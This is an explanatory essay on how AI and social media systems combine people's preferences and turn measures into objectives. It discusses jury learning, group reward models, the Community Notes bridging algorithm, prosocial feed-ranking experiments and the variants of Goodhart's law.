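*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the developer choose openly the mix of people whose judgements count. The researchers train a model to predict how each person in a dataset would label a new item. The developer then decides how many seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics. The software fills each seat by drawing at random from the people who fit it, predicts each juror's label and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median of their averages.

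A 12-seat jury with eight members from A and four from B would give X an average of about 0.63, ahead of Y's 0.60. Moving one seat from A to B would lower X to about 0.57, and Y would win. This method still averages scores, but anyone can see how the seats are allocated and argue about it. A developer could also vary the allocation by subject, for example by giving disabled people more seats when the question is whether a joke demeans them.

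The jurors are predictions, however, so if the dataset contains few people from a group, giving that group extra seats adds weight to a poor prediction of what its members think. The method also needs records of who gave each label and what groups they belong to, which many datasets lack, including the one used in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*.

### A reward model for each group

A developer can train several reward models for a chatbot, each on the comparisons made by one segment of the population. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reviews ways to use them. One is to use different models for different responses, so that the chatbot's replies vary over repeated use instead of all resembling the most popular type. Another is to give each user a personal reward model. Nobody supplies enough ratings to train one from scratch, so the developer can model each person's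 taste as a mixture of a few common patterns and estimate the mixture from a handful of choices.

A developer who wants one chatbot for everybody still has to combine the models. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a method called MaxMin-RLHF, which pursues an egalitarian objective so that majority views do not dominate. In its simplest form the objective is:

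choose the chatbot that maximizes the lowest of r̄(A), r̄(B), …

where r̄(A) is the average reward that group A's model gives to the chatbot's replies. This is the last rule in the table, and it raises a difficulty that approval rates avoid. Because a reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between its scores, a score of 2 from A's model and 3 from B's does not show that A is worse off. Somebody has to put the two scales on a common footing, and that decision affects which group counts as the less satisfied.

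Keeping the models separate can still involve averaging. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses a proof that, under certain conditions, the best single chatbot for several types of user is the one that maximizes their average reward. Finding that chatbot may require knowing each rater's type, which is often unknown. The paper also describes models that predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. Such a model could distinguish a reply that divides raters from one that everybody finds acceptable.

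Newer datasets make these methods more practical. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes PRISM, which links people's ratings of chatbots to their backgrounds, and the Community Alignment Dataset, which shows why raters need varied replies to choose from. If every reply has the same cheerful tone, raters who prefer a drier one cannot express that preference.

The grouping is a weak point. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) objects that people's preferences shift and that it can be unclear who belongs to a group. It also raises concerns about what extreme personalization would do to society, and proposes a small set of reward models that need not match any predefined group. Personal models can give two users chatbots with different manners, but they don't help with decisions that apply to everyone, such as whether a public post gets a warning label.

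### Agreeing on written principles

People can also discuss what they want before anyone counts their answers. In the Habermas machine, an AI mediator developed at Google DeepMind, participants write their opinions on a question and a language model drafts statements the group might accept. Participants rank the drafts and criticize the leading one, and the model revises it. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting list.

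That project used Polis, an online tool that groups participants by how they vote and promotes statements that have support across the groups (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022, *Birdwatch*). It does so by multiplying the groups' approval rates, which gives the same ranking as their geometric mean. Deliberation of this kind therefore still relies on a rule for combining votes.

Discussion can change people's minds, which no averaging rule can do. But people may accept the same written principle and understand it differently, so that part of their disagreement appears only when someone applies it. For example, two groups might both endorse "be warm without being insincere" and then disagree about whether half the replies follow it.

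### The algorithm behind Community Notes

Bridging means ranking items higher when people who usually disagree with each other approve of them. The best-known example is Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them as helpful or not. X displays a note to everyone only if raters with different viewpoints support it.

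The software does not ask anybody about their politics. It infers viewpoints from past ratings by a method called matrix factorization, which predicts each rating from a few numbers about the rater and the note. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, give this formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

An actual rating is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The term μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is the leniency of rater u. The rater's viewpoint fᵤ and the slant fₙ of note n are positions on a single scale. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. The remaining term, iₙ, is the helpfulness that leniency and viewpoint cannot explain, and it serves as the note's score.

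The software starts with none of these numbers except the ratings. It searches for the values that minimize:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The added terms penalize large values, and in the 2022 version the penalty on iₙ was five times the penalty on viewpoint and slant. The software therefore attributes as much approval as it can to shared viewpoint, and a note scores high only if raters at different points on the scale find it helpful.

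Suppose X and Y are notes, and the software has placed group A at +1 and group B at −1. Let μ be 0.5, and ignore leniency and the penalties. X then has a slant of 0.4 and a score of 0, because 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.9 for A and 0.5 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.1 for B. Y has no slant and a score of 0.1, so it ranks above X despite having fewer approvals.

The score reflects how a rater at zero on the scale would respond, so it depends on where zero is. If the software had placed A at +0.6 and B at −1.4, with the same distance between them, X would score 0.16 and beat Y. The software sets the zero point while minimizing errors and penalties, and this seemingly technical choice helps determine how much the larger group counts.

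Neither note would have appeared in 2022, when the threshold was 0.40. Notes at −0.08 or below counted as unhelpful, and those in between needed more ratings. The software ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes. This removed about half of the raters. X has changed details since then, but *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) still uses iₙ to measure how helpful notes are, including notes written by AI.

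### How well Community Notes works

Bridging did better than a simple vote in Twitter's own surveys. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by matrix factorization, the bridging method, were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes that had won at least 84% of the vote, the reduction was 22%. Republicans' opinion of the notes improved more than Democrats'. However, the company used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate the winner's effect. A survey in April 2022, with different notes, found a reduction of 26%.

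More recent evidence suggests that the notes work when they appear, but often appear late or not at all. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) quotes a study of 237,180 annotated posts and their reposts, which found that notes reduce a post's spread but often miss its early, most viral stage. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health. The first note typically came 10.4 hours after the misleading post, and a verdict took another 7.2 hours. About 88% of the notes never received a verdict. The share of all English-language notes that X published fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Study finds most of X’s Community Notes never see the light* (2025).

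Some unpublished notes did not deserve to appear, and Twitter deliberately accepted missing some good notes to avoid showing bad ones. Posts already known to be false give a better indication of what the system misses. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, checked 189 posts containing false claims about the US midterm elections and found that only 13 had a note (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims*, 2026).

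A few raters also have a great deal of influence. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found that about 20% of the 1.3 million raters supplied 80% of the ratings, and that the most active were also the most politically one-sided. When they ran X's published code without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) were no longer displayed.

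*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes replacing iₙ in the formula with ρᵤ × iₙ. The factor ρᵤ is larger for raters whose judgements, after adjusting for viewpoint, better match the emerging scores. On heavily rated notes, this matched the existing algorithm's accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. Accuracy here means closeness to a note's final score, because there is no agreed list of good notes to test against.

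### Objections to bridging

Critics expect bridging to favour bland content, since saying nothing important is the easiest way to please both sides. But a note has to be helpful to both sides, and an empty one would not be. Notes that changed what readers believed were evidently not empty. This argument applies only to the notes that are shown, however. In comments to Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, critics of such systems wrote that notes tend to appear on low-stakes posts while the most divisive falsehoods go uncorrected, and the midterm figures are consistent with that. A feed has a little more freedom, because it must show something. In a field trial reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) replaced some political posts with others that a language model predicted both parties would value.

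Bridging can also suppress a minority that is right. If 90% of B and 10% of A approve of an accurate note, its geometric mean is 0.3, the same as X's. The mean of all raters would score the note about as low, at 0.34. Bridging at least lets B block what A alone wants, but that does little to help B get a correction published. Dropping raters who often disagree with the provisional result adds to the problem, because it removes careless people but also anyone who notices an error before the rest do. The ρᵤ weights could have a similar effect.

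Any rule that counts groups also depends on how someone defines the groups. Suppose a developer divides the same 100 raters by age instead, and X's supporters are spread evenly between young and old. In each age group, 66% would then approve of X and 60% would approve of Y, so X would have the higher geometric mean. Community Notes avoids naming groups by finding the main division in the ratings. Goyal and colleagues defend using a single scale on the grounds that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress.

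That defence is weaker outside the United States. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns that divisions of religion, language, ethnicity and caste may not fit on one axis. If so, the majority groups could agree on a note that is false or harmful to a minority, and the software would treat their agreement as broad support. The Board recommends extreme caution in such countries, and that Meta start in places similar to those where it already has data.

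A more general objection comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1951 that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet several reasonable conditions at once. The method must work whatever rankings people submit and always produce a consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must place it higher. The group's ranking of two options must not depend on how people rank a third, and no single person may always decide the result.

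Majority voting can fail to produce a favourite when raters disagree. Suppose one rater ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each reply loses to another.

Some rules are still better than others under Arrow's theorem, and the theorem does not apply directly to rules that use approval rates or scores, which contain more information than rankings. The mean of all raters' scores will always put X, Y and any third post in a consistent order. But averaging scores assumes that the same number means the same thing from everyone, and a rater who gives a reply 60 out of 100 may be just as pleased with it as another who gives it 80.

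## Putting the measure into an objective

A score has no effect on a system until a developer decides how the system should use it. Suppose the developer of a feed has a well-tested score, from 0 to 1, for how much hostility between political parties each post contains, and wants the feed to show people less of that hostility. The developer could write this goal into an objective in at least five ways, each based on different assumptions.

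### Five ways to specify an objective

The simplest is to add a weighted term to the ranking formula:

score of post = predicted engagement − λ × hostility

Suppose a post's score is its predicted engagement minus λ times its hostility. Post P has a predicted engagement of 0.9 and a hostility of 0.8, while post Q has 0.5 and 0.1. If λ is 0.5, P leads by 0.50 to 0.45. If λ is 1, Q leads by 0.40 to 0.10. The order changes at a λ of about 0.57. The weight λ sets how much engagement the developer will give up to avoid a unit of hostility. A weighted term assumes that such a rate exists and is the same for every post, so high enough engagement can offset any amount of hostility.

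The developer could instead set a limit, for example by never showing a post with a hostility score above 0.7, however engaging it is. But below the limit, hostility doesn't affect the ranking, so a post scoring 0.69 is treated the same as one scoring 0.1. The score therefore has to be accurate near the cut-off, where a small error decides whether a post appears. A limit on the average hostility of the whole feed avoids that problem, but it may be impossible to meet if there are too few calm posts, as might happen on the day after a disputed election.

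Developers can train a reward model on people's comparisons of posts instead of writing a formula for hostility. This helps with qualities that people recognize more easily than they can describe. The method assumes that raters can see the quality in the text itself. A rater can judge whether a chatbot's reply sounds warm, but can only guess whether a month of such replies would make the user kinder to other people.

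With any of these methods, the system pursues the finished objective everywhere, including in situations the designer never considered. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose treating the written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted:

P(true goal | written objective) ∝ P(written objective | true goal) × P(true goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Designers tend to write objectives that work well in the situations they have in mind, so a goal becomes more probable if the written objective serves it well in those situations. If two goals differ only in other situations, the written objective gives no evidence about which is right. In the paper's main example, a designer tells a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass, forgetting that the real terrain also contains lava. She could have written the same instructions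 whatever she thought of lava, so the robot remains uncertain about it, plans cautiously and goes round. Similarly, if a designer had tested a hostility term only on American election posts, a feed built this way might not change the ranking of posts about a foreign civil war. The method assumes that the objective worked in the situations the designer tested, and that there is one true goal to infer. The second assumption fails if the people in charge of the feed want different things from it.

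The developer can also write a rubric that explains what counts as hostile and have a language model score each post against it. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to chatbots in *Constitutional AI*. A model compared pairs of responses using written principles, and its choices were used to train a reward model for harmlessness. Outsiders can read and criticize the rubric or principles, and a company can use them to guide its staff. But the method assumes that the model applies the words as their writers meant them.

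### How three research fields treat social context

The several fields that research objectives picture the people around a system differently. In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) compare AI safety, fair machine learning and human-in-the-loop autonomy, which studies machines, such as partly automated cars, that share control with people. They argue that each field's view of society reflects the particular dangers of earlier technologies.

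Broadly, AI safety researchers worry about a powerful system pursuing the wrong objective, and treat social context mainly as human preferences for the system to learn. Researchers in fair machine learning worry about decisions that disadvantage some groups, so they treat those groups and the institutions making the decisions as the context. Researchers in human-in-the-loop autonomy worry mainly about accidents, and treat the behaviour of operators and bystanders as the context.

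Andrus and colleagues examine how each field responds to "traps" that Selbst and colleagues described in 2019. These include treating a formula as the full meaning of a concept such as fairness, overlooking how a system changes the behaviour of the people around it, and forgetting that the best solution may not be technical.

A safety researcher might ask whether the ranker could lower the hostility score without reducing hostility. A fairness researcher might check whether the classifier marks one community's ordinary speech as hostile, and an autonomy researcher might study how users scroll once the feed changes. A team trained in one field could easily miss the other two problems. Andrus and colleagues propose teaching graduate students across all three fields, but they argue from the fields' histories and did not test whether such teaching leads to better systems.

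### From a survey scale to a score for each post

Jia and colleagues built a working ranker from a survey scale for one quality. They call its objective a societal objective function, meaning one built from an established social science measure.

They started with eight attitudes that political scientists had measured in a study of 32,059 people. These were dislike of the other party's supporters (partisan animosity), support for undemocratic practices such as rejecting an election result after losing, approval of violence against opponents, willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates from one's own party, resistance to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, reluctance to mix with the other side, and biased judgement of political facts.

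A survey measures a person's attitudes, but a ranking algorithm has to score posts, so the researchers asked how far each post would promote each attitude in its readers. This is harder to judge, because coders have to predict readers' reactions from the words. Two members of the team rated 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on each attitude. For partisan animosity, a post started at 1 and gained a point for partisan name-calling and another for emotion or exaggeration. The eight ratings added up to a total between 8 and 24. The coders' totals had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.895, which is high, but people who had not helped to write the coding guide might agree less.

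The team then turned the guide into eight prompts for the language model GPT-4, refined them on 205 of the posts and tested them on the other 200. The model's totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the coders' totals. Agreement on individual attitudes varied widely, with an alpha of 0.81 for partisan animosity but −0.09, slightly worse than chance, for support for undemocratic practices. The coders had given 99% of the test posts the lowest rating for that last attitude, so it hardly affected the total. The correlation between totals is therefore almost no evidence that the model can recognize support for undemocratic practices, even though the objective is named after democracy.

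The prompts also measure something broader than the survey did, because all eight count emotion or exaggeration as a sign of the attitude. Taken literally, six of them would give a 2 to a post with strong emotion but no other sign, so its total across the eight attitudes would be at least 14, compared with 8 for a post with none of the signs. The other two prompts have no rule for a post that is merely emotional. The coders seem to have applied the prompts less literally, since a literal reading would have given many more posts a 2 for support for undemocratic practices.

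An angry post about a miscarriage of justice could therefore move down the feed along with the insults. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice, and recommend balancing several values rather than pursuing only one. Rewriting the prompts would be the surest way to fix this problem, and anyone can check them because the paper prints them in full.

### Testing the ranking on readers

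Jia and colleagues tested whether ranking by the human coders' totals had the desired effect before they automated the scores. They recommend that companies do the same. If ranking by the best available labels does not have that effect, there is no point in building a classifier to imitate them.

A March 2023 experiment randomly assigned 1,380 American supporters of the two main parties to seven groups. Six groups read 60 political posts on a mock platform, taking about seven minutes on average, and the seventh saw no feed. Everyone then rated the parties on a feeling thermometer. Partisan animosity was calculated as 100 minus each person's rating of the opposing party.

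| Feed | Average animosity |
|---|---|
| Ranked by engagement | 78.7 |
| Balanced between liberal and conservative posts | 77.5 |
| Ranked by engagement, with warnings over anti-democratic posts | 75.0 |
| Ranked by engagement, with anti-democratic posts replaced | 74.4 |
| Newest first | 73.6 |
| Most anti-democratic posts last (downranking) | 73.3 |
| No feed | 70.1 |

Downranking reduced animosity by about 5 degrees compared with ranking by engagement, or 0.25 standard deviations. Replacing the worst posts reduced it by 0.20. Neither change made people less satisfied with the feed, and people spent about as long on the downranked feed as on the engagement feed. Warnings worked less well. People who saw them felt a much greater threat to free speech than people with any other feed, and Republicans in that group reported slightly more animosity than Republicans with the engagement feed.

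The newest-first feed did as well as downranking, so much of the benefit may have come from dropping the engagement ranking rather than from the score. The feed with replacements provides better evidence for the score, because it kept the engagement ranking and changed only which posts appeared. People who saw no feed had the lowest average, though the difference between them and the downranking group could be due to chance. Downranking may therefore have limited the effect of reading 60 political posts in a row, without making anyone warmer than before.

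A second experiment in June 2023, with 558 people, used GPT-4's scores in place of the coders' totals for one group. Average animosity was 69.3 with the model's scores, 69.0 with the coders' and 74.8 with the engagement ranking. The effect size with the model's scores was again 0.25, so its mistakes did not noticeably weaken the result. This experiment had no newest-first feed, so it could not test whether the automated score would do better than sorting posts by date.

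In both experiments, people gave their ratings immediately after reading an unfamiliar feed of only political posts. Jia and colleagues cite estimates that politics makes up only 6% of posts on Twitter and 2% on Facebook. An ordinary feed would therefore contain much less of what the score was supposed to change.

### Reranking people's own feeds

In the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the same eight attitudes on people's real feeds. *Science* published the study in 2025.

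Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed on X and sent it to the researchers' server. There, a language model counted how many of the eight attitudes each political post expressed, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The count served as a threshold rather than a weight, so the system could push a post with four of the attitudes far down the feed but did not act on a post with three.

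The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. At least 5% of the posts in each person's feed were about politics or social issues. For the first three days, the extension left all feeds unchanged, and the model flagged about a tenth of the posts people saw. For the next seven days, the extension pushed flagged posts down for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group. Exposure to flagged posts fell by 91% in the first group and rose by 23% in the second.

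According to the preprint, people who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Stray and colleagues cite the published version's effect as 2.1 degrees. The preprint's 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees of warming and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees of cooling, so either effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The direction of the effects is more persuasive than their size, because the two treatments moved people in opposite directions, as they should if the flagged posts affect how people feel.

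In short surveys within the feed, the effects on warmth were slightly larger, and people who saw fewer flagged posts were about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale. The effects on emotions did not appear in the final survey, which asked about the past week. The treatments had no significant effect on how often people liked or reposted, or on how long they spent on X. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so it is unlikely that many gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

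These results contrast with the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, in which newest-first feeds, fewer reshared posts and fewer like-minded sources had no detectable effect on polarization. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that such changes are too diffuse, because they alter the order or source of posts without singling out the ones that polarize people. That would explain the difference, but their participants also had unusually political feeds. Politics and social issues made up 32% of the posts they saw, so the same ranker would have less to remove from a less political feed.

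### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues ran a longer and broader test, from September 2024 to February 2025. Their browser extension changed the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, X and Reddit during and after the American presidential election. They split 9,386 people between a control group with unchanged rankings and five groups, each with a different ranker. Academic judges chose three of the rankers in a competition, and the researchers picked the other two.

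The researchers' two rankers used Perspective, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which partly funded those tests. *Uprank Bridging* reordered posts and comments by their average score for six constructive attributes: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also subtracted negative attributes:

score = constructive average − ½ × divisive average − ½ × toxic average

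The divisive attributes include fearmongering and moral outrage, and the toxic ones include insults and threats. Suppose one post has averages of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, and another has 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The first ranker uses only the first average, so it ranks the first post higher, by 0.5 to 0.3. The second ranker subtracts half of each of the other two averages, so it ranks the second post higher, because the first post scores 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.1 and the second scores 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.2. Neither formula includes engagement, but engagement still mattered because both rankers could only reorder posts that the platform had already selected.

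The competition's winners changed which posts people saw. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of a feed with posts that a language model rated as ideologically surprising, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration. *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about politics or social issues with others that a language model predicted both parties would value, and ranked those posts by the lower of their two party scores, highest first. *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable news sources across the political spectrum, which made up at most 15% of what a person saw.

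When moving to a live system, the researchers dropped a nuance classifier because it mostly detected long comments, and a profanity measure because its classifier wrongly flagged too many constructive posts. Each ranker had only half a second to respond, so *Challenging Stereotypes* used a small, fast classifier to decide which posts to remove, while a large language model scored the possible replacements in advance. The team never systematically checked the model that predicted what average Republicans and Democrats would value, so the weak result for *Diverse Approval* may be due to poor predictions rather than a problem with the idea itself.

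The main measure of affective polarization combined feeling thermometers with questions about how comfortable people were having friends in each party. Across all five rankers, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. But people reported worse experiences on the platforms, with an index of those experiences falling by 0.038 standard deviations. The index covered whether people had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world.

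The table shows the estimates for each ranker. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and the last three columns show changes in active time in minutes per day. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarization | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
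| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Polarization fell in every group, though only two of the five reductions were individually significant. *Add News* reduced it most but also harmed people's experiences most, perhaps because news is often unpleasant. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarization almost as much with no significant harm to people's experiences, which makes it the more promising of the two. But it was not significantly better than *Uprank Bridging*, so the experiment does not show that demoting toxic posts helped.

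Stray and colleagues report overall changes in active time of −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit and +0.32 on X. They conclude that a platform could reduce polarization without necessarily losing engagement. The figure for X calls for caution because all three overall figures are almost identical to the paper's separate estimates for the two Perspective rankers combined, and the five individual estimates for X average only about +0.13. The paper does not explain the match. The table does support the more modest conclusion that X's own ranking was probably not already maximizing time on the site, since some prosocial rankers increased it. Given people's answers about their experiences, longer visits do not mean that they were happier with the site.

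The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news, which *Add News* had been designed to improve. Trust in people generally did rise slightly, as measured by a version of the "most people can be trusted" question. Among Harvard students, that question had predicted trustworthy behaviour better than trusting behaviour.

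### How much the small effects matter

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny. Assuming normal distributions, a randomly chosen person with a changed feed would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 50.8% of the time. For the effect of 0.25 in Jia and colleagues' experiments, the figure would be about 57%.

Stray and colleagues compare their result with the long-term trend in the United States, where the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year. In their study, the gap shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40, which would offset about two and a half years of growth. The comparison illustrates the size of the effect, but it does not mean that the rankers reversed two and a half years of the underlying causes of division. The 1.5-degree fall is also not significant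 at the 5% level on its own, unlike the change in the combined index.

Another reason for caution is that the team registered ten main outcomes in advance, and with that many, one could easily pass the usual 5% test by luck. Based on the published estimates and standard errors, the fall in polarization has a p-value of roughly 0.02. A strict correction for ten tests would lower the threshold to 0.005. The worsening of people's experiences would still pass, but the fall in polarization would not. However, all five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, and two other field experiments, including Piccardi and colleagues', found falls of similar size. Together, the studies make a small real effect more likely than a chance result.

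Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide launch to have a larger effect, which is plausible but untested. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants spent about eight and a half active minutes a day on the three platforms combined, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. A platform could also change everyone's feed at once and keep the change indefinitely. A recent review of other attempts to reduce polarization found an average effect of 5.4 degrees, but most of the attempts were single sessions, and the reviewers doubted that the effects would last or that the methods could reach many people. The final survey in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge came three to four months after most of the rankers had started, which Stray and colleagues think is long enough for users to adjust.

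### Who took part

Recruiters for Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people, of whom 17,095 installed the extension. The sample is the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. Only about 53% of them answered either of the two later surveys, and the last one received 3,739 responses. About 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

People dropped out at similar rates whichever ranker they had, so attrition probably did not create the differences between groups. But the people who stayed were not necessarily typical of social media users. They were willing to let researchers record their feeds for months in return for a small payment, and someone who hated the new ranking could remove the extension and never answer another survey. Attrition was lower in Piccardi and colleagues' ten-day experiment, where 1,256 of the 1,662 people who qualified finished.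 But that study included only Democrats and Republicans, so it cannot show how the ranking affects the many Americans who support neither party.

### Who chose the values

Researchers decided what all these rankers should favour. Two researchers wrote and applied Jia and colleagues' coding guide, and academic judges selected the winning entries in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Participants agreed to the experiments, but nobody asked them whether a feed should reduce animosity.

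Jia and colleagues reply that feeds already contain values, because ranking by engagement also determines how much political hostility people see. They want those values to be explicit and adjustable. This answers the claim that leaving the feed alone would be neutral, but it does not show that these eight attitudes are the right ones to put in the formula. Jia and colleagues accept that their method does not settle who should choose the values, and that somebody could use it to spread harmful content.

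Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it, but some details of their rankers go further. *Challenging Stereotypes* excluded posts with strongly liberal or strongly conservative framing from those it inserted, as well as posts it scored as too pessimistic. A campaigner could reasonably object that such a feed favours people who are content with how things are.

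Treating the two parties equally would not answer that objection, and the experiments provide only partial evidence of equal treatment. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Piccardi and colleagues found a significant difference between the parties in how much the rankings changed people's feelings. But a ranker could affect both parties' readers equally while demoting one party's posts far more often. A platform would have to publish how often its ranker demotes each party's posts, and people would still disagree about whether uneven rates reflect bias or real differences in how the two sides write.

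### Warmth and the health of democracy

A feeling thermometer measures warmth, which is at best a proxy for the health of a democracy. The outcomes closest to democracy itself did not change. Support for undemocratic practices stayed the same in Jia and colleagues' first experiment, as did support for political violence in Stray and colleagues'. Jia and colleagues point out that such attitudes are harder to shift in a short time than feelings about the other party.

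Scholars also disagree about whether affective polarization damages democracy. Some studies associate it with weaker support for democratic norms. In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability? Maybe Not* (2023), Broockman, Kalla and Westwood changed how warmly people felt towards their political opponents and found no resulting change in support for those norms. If they are right, a developer who wants to protect democracy should not expect raising thermometer ratings to help much. There is a better reason to use the ratings if the goal is for people to be able to live and work with their opponents.

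Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, by similar amounts, although neither change was statistically significant on its own. If the estimates are right, about half of the fall in polarization came from people liking their own party less. A developer who had defined the goal as warmth towards the other party would count only the half that came from people liking that party more.

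### Authors who had no reason to adapt

All these experiments changed what readers saw, but none involved the people who write posts. In the two field experiments, the politicians, journalists and other users who appeared in participants' feeds did not know about the new rankings, and they had nothing to gain by writing differently because nearly all of their readers still had the old ones.

If a platform adopted one of these rankers for everyone, users would soon notice which posts did well. Stray and colleagues expect this to help, because politicians and journalists who want an audience would write more constructively. But users might also learn what raises the classifiers' scores. Personal stories make up a sixth of the constructive average in the Perspective rankers, so a campaign could try to raise the score of an attack on its opponents by opening with one. After Facebook changed its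 ranking in 2018, some publishers and political parties changed what they posted in ways the company had not intended.

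## Why a measure departs from the quality once it is optimised

A measure that has passed every test of validity can become misleading because a system has started to optimise it, even when no publisher or campaign is trying to exploit it.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The economist Charles Goodhart gave the best-known version of this observation in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. For example, a central bank may notice that prices rise when people hold more of a certain kind of money, and try to control prices by restricting it. Banks and their customers then switch to other kinds, and the old pattern disappears. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the same decade that the more people base decisions on a social indicator, the more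 pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor.

The most familiar wording today is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits this wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern formulation to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

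*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It describes four mechanisms, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, whereas the familiar wording of the law does not explain how a measure fails.

### Four mechanisms

Suppose a developer uses a classifier to score 1,000 chatbot replies for warmth and keeps the ten with the highest scores. Those ten are probably warmer than average, but they also tend to be ones the classifier overrated. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, and it occurs with every inexact measure.

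Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into a range where the usual relationship between the measure and the quality no longer holds. In ordinary replies, a sentence of sympathy adds warmth, so a classifier trained on them may learn that more sympathy is always better. It would then give a very high score to a reply with 15 such sentences, which most readers would find insincere. This may happen because the learned rule is too simple, or because the relationship itself changes beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this mechanism especially frightening because a system's behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

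In causal Goodhart, the developer's own action breaks the relationship between the measure and the quality. Users who trust a medical chatbot tend not to look up its answers elsewhere, so a developer might reasonably treat lookups as a sign of distrust. If the developer removes the links to outside sources, lookups will fall and measured trust will rise, but users' attitudes will not change. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even to someone who understood the original relationship perfectly.

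In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit a measure to pursue their own goals. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* gives the example of colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid a bounty for rats' tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. The seller of a worthless food supplement could similarly exploit Facebook's "broad trust" score by paying for clicks from accounts across the political spectrum, so that the audience looks diverse.

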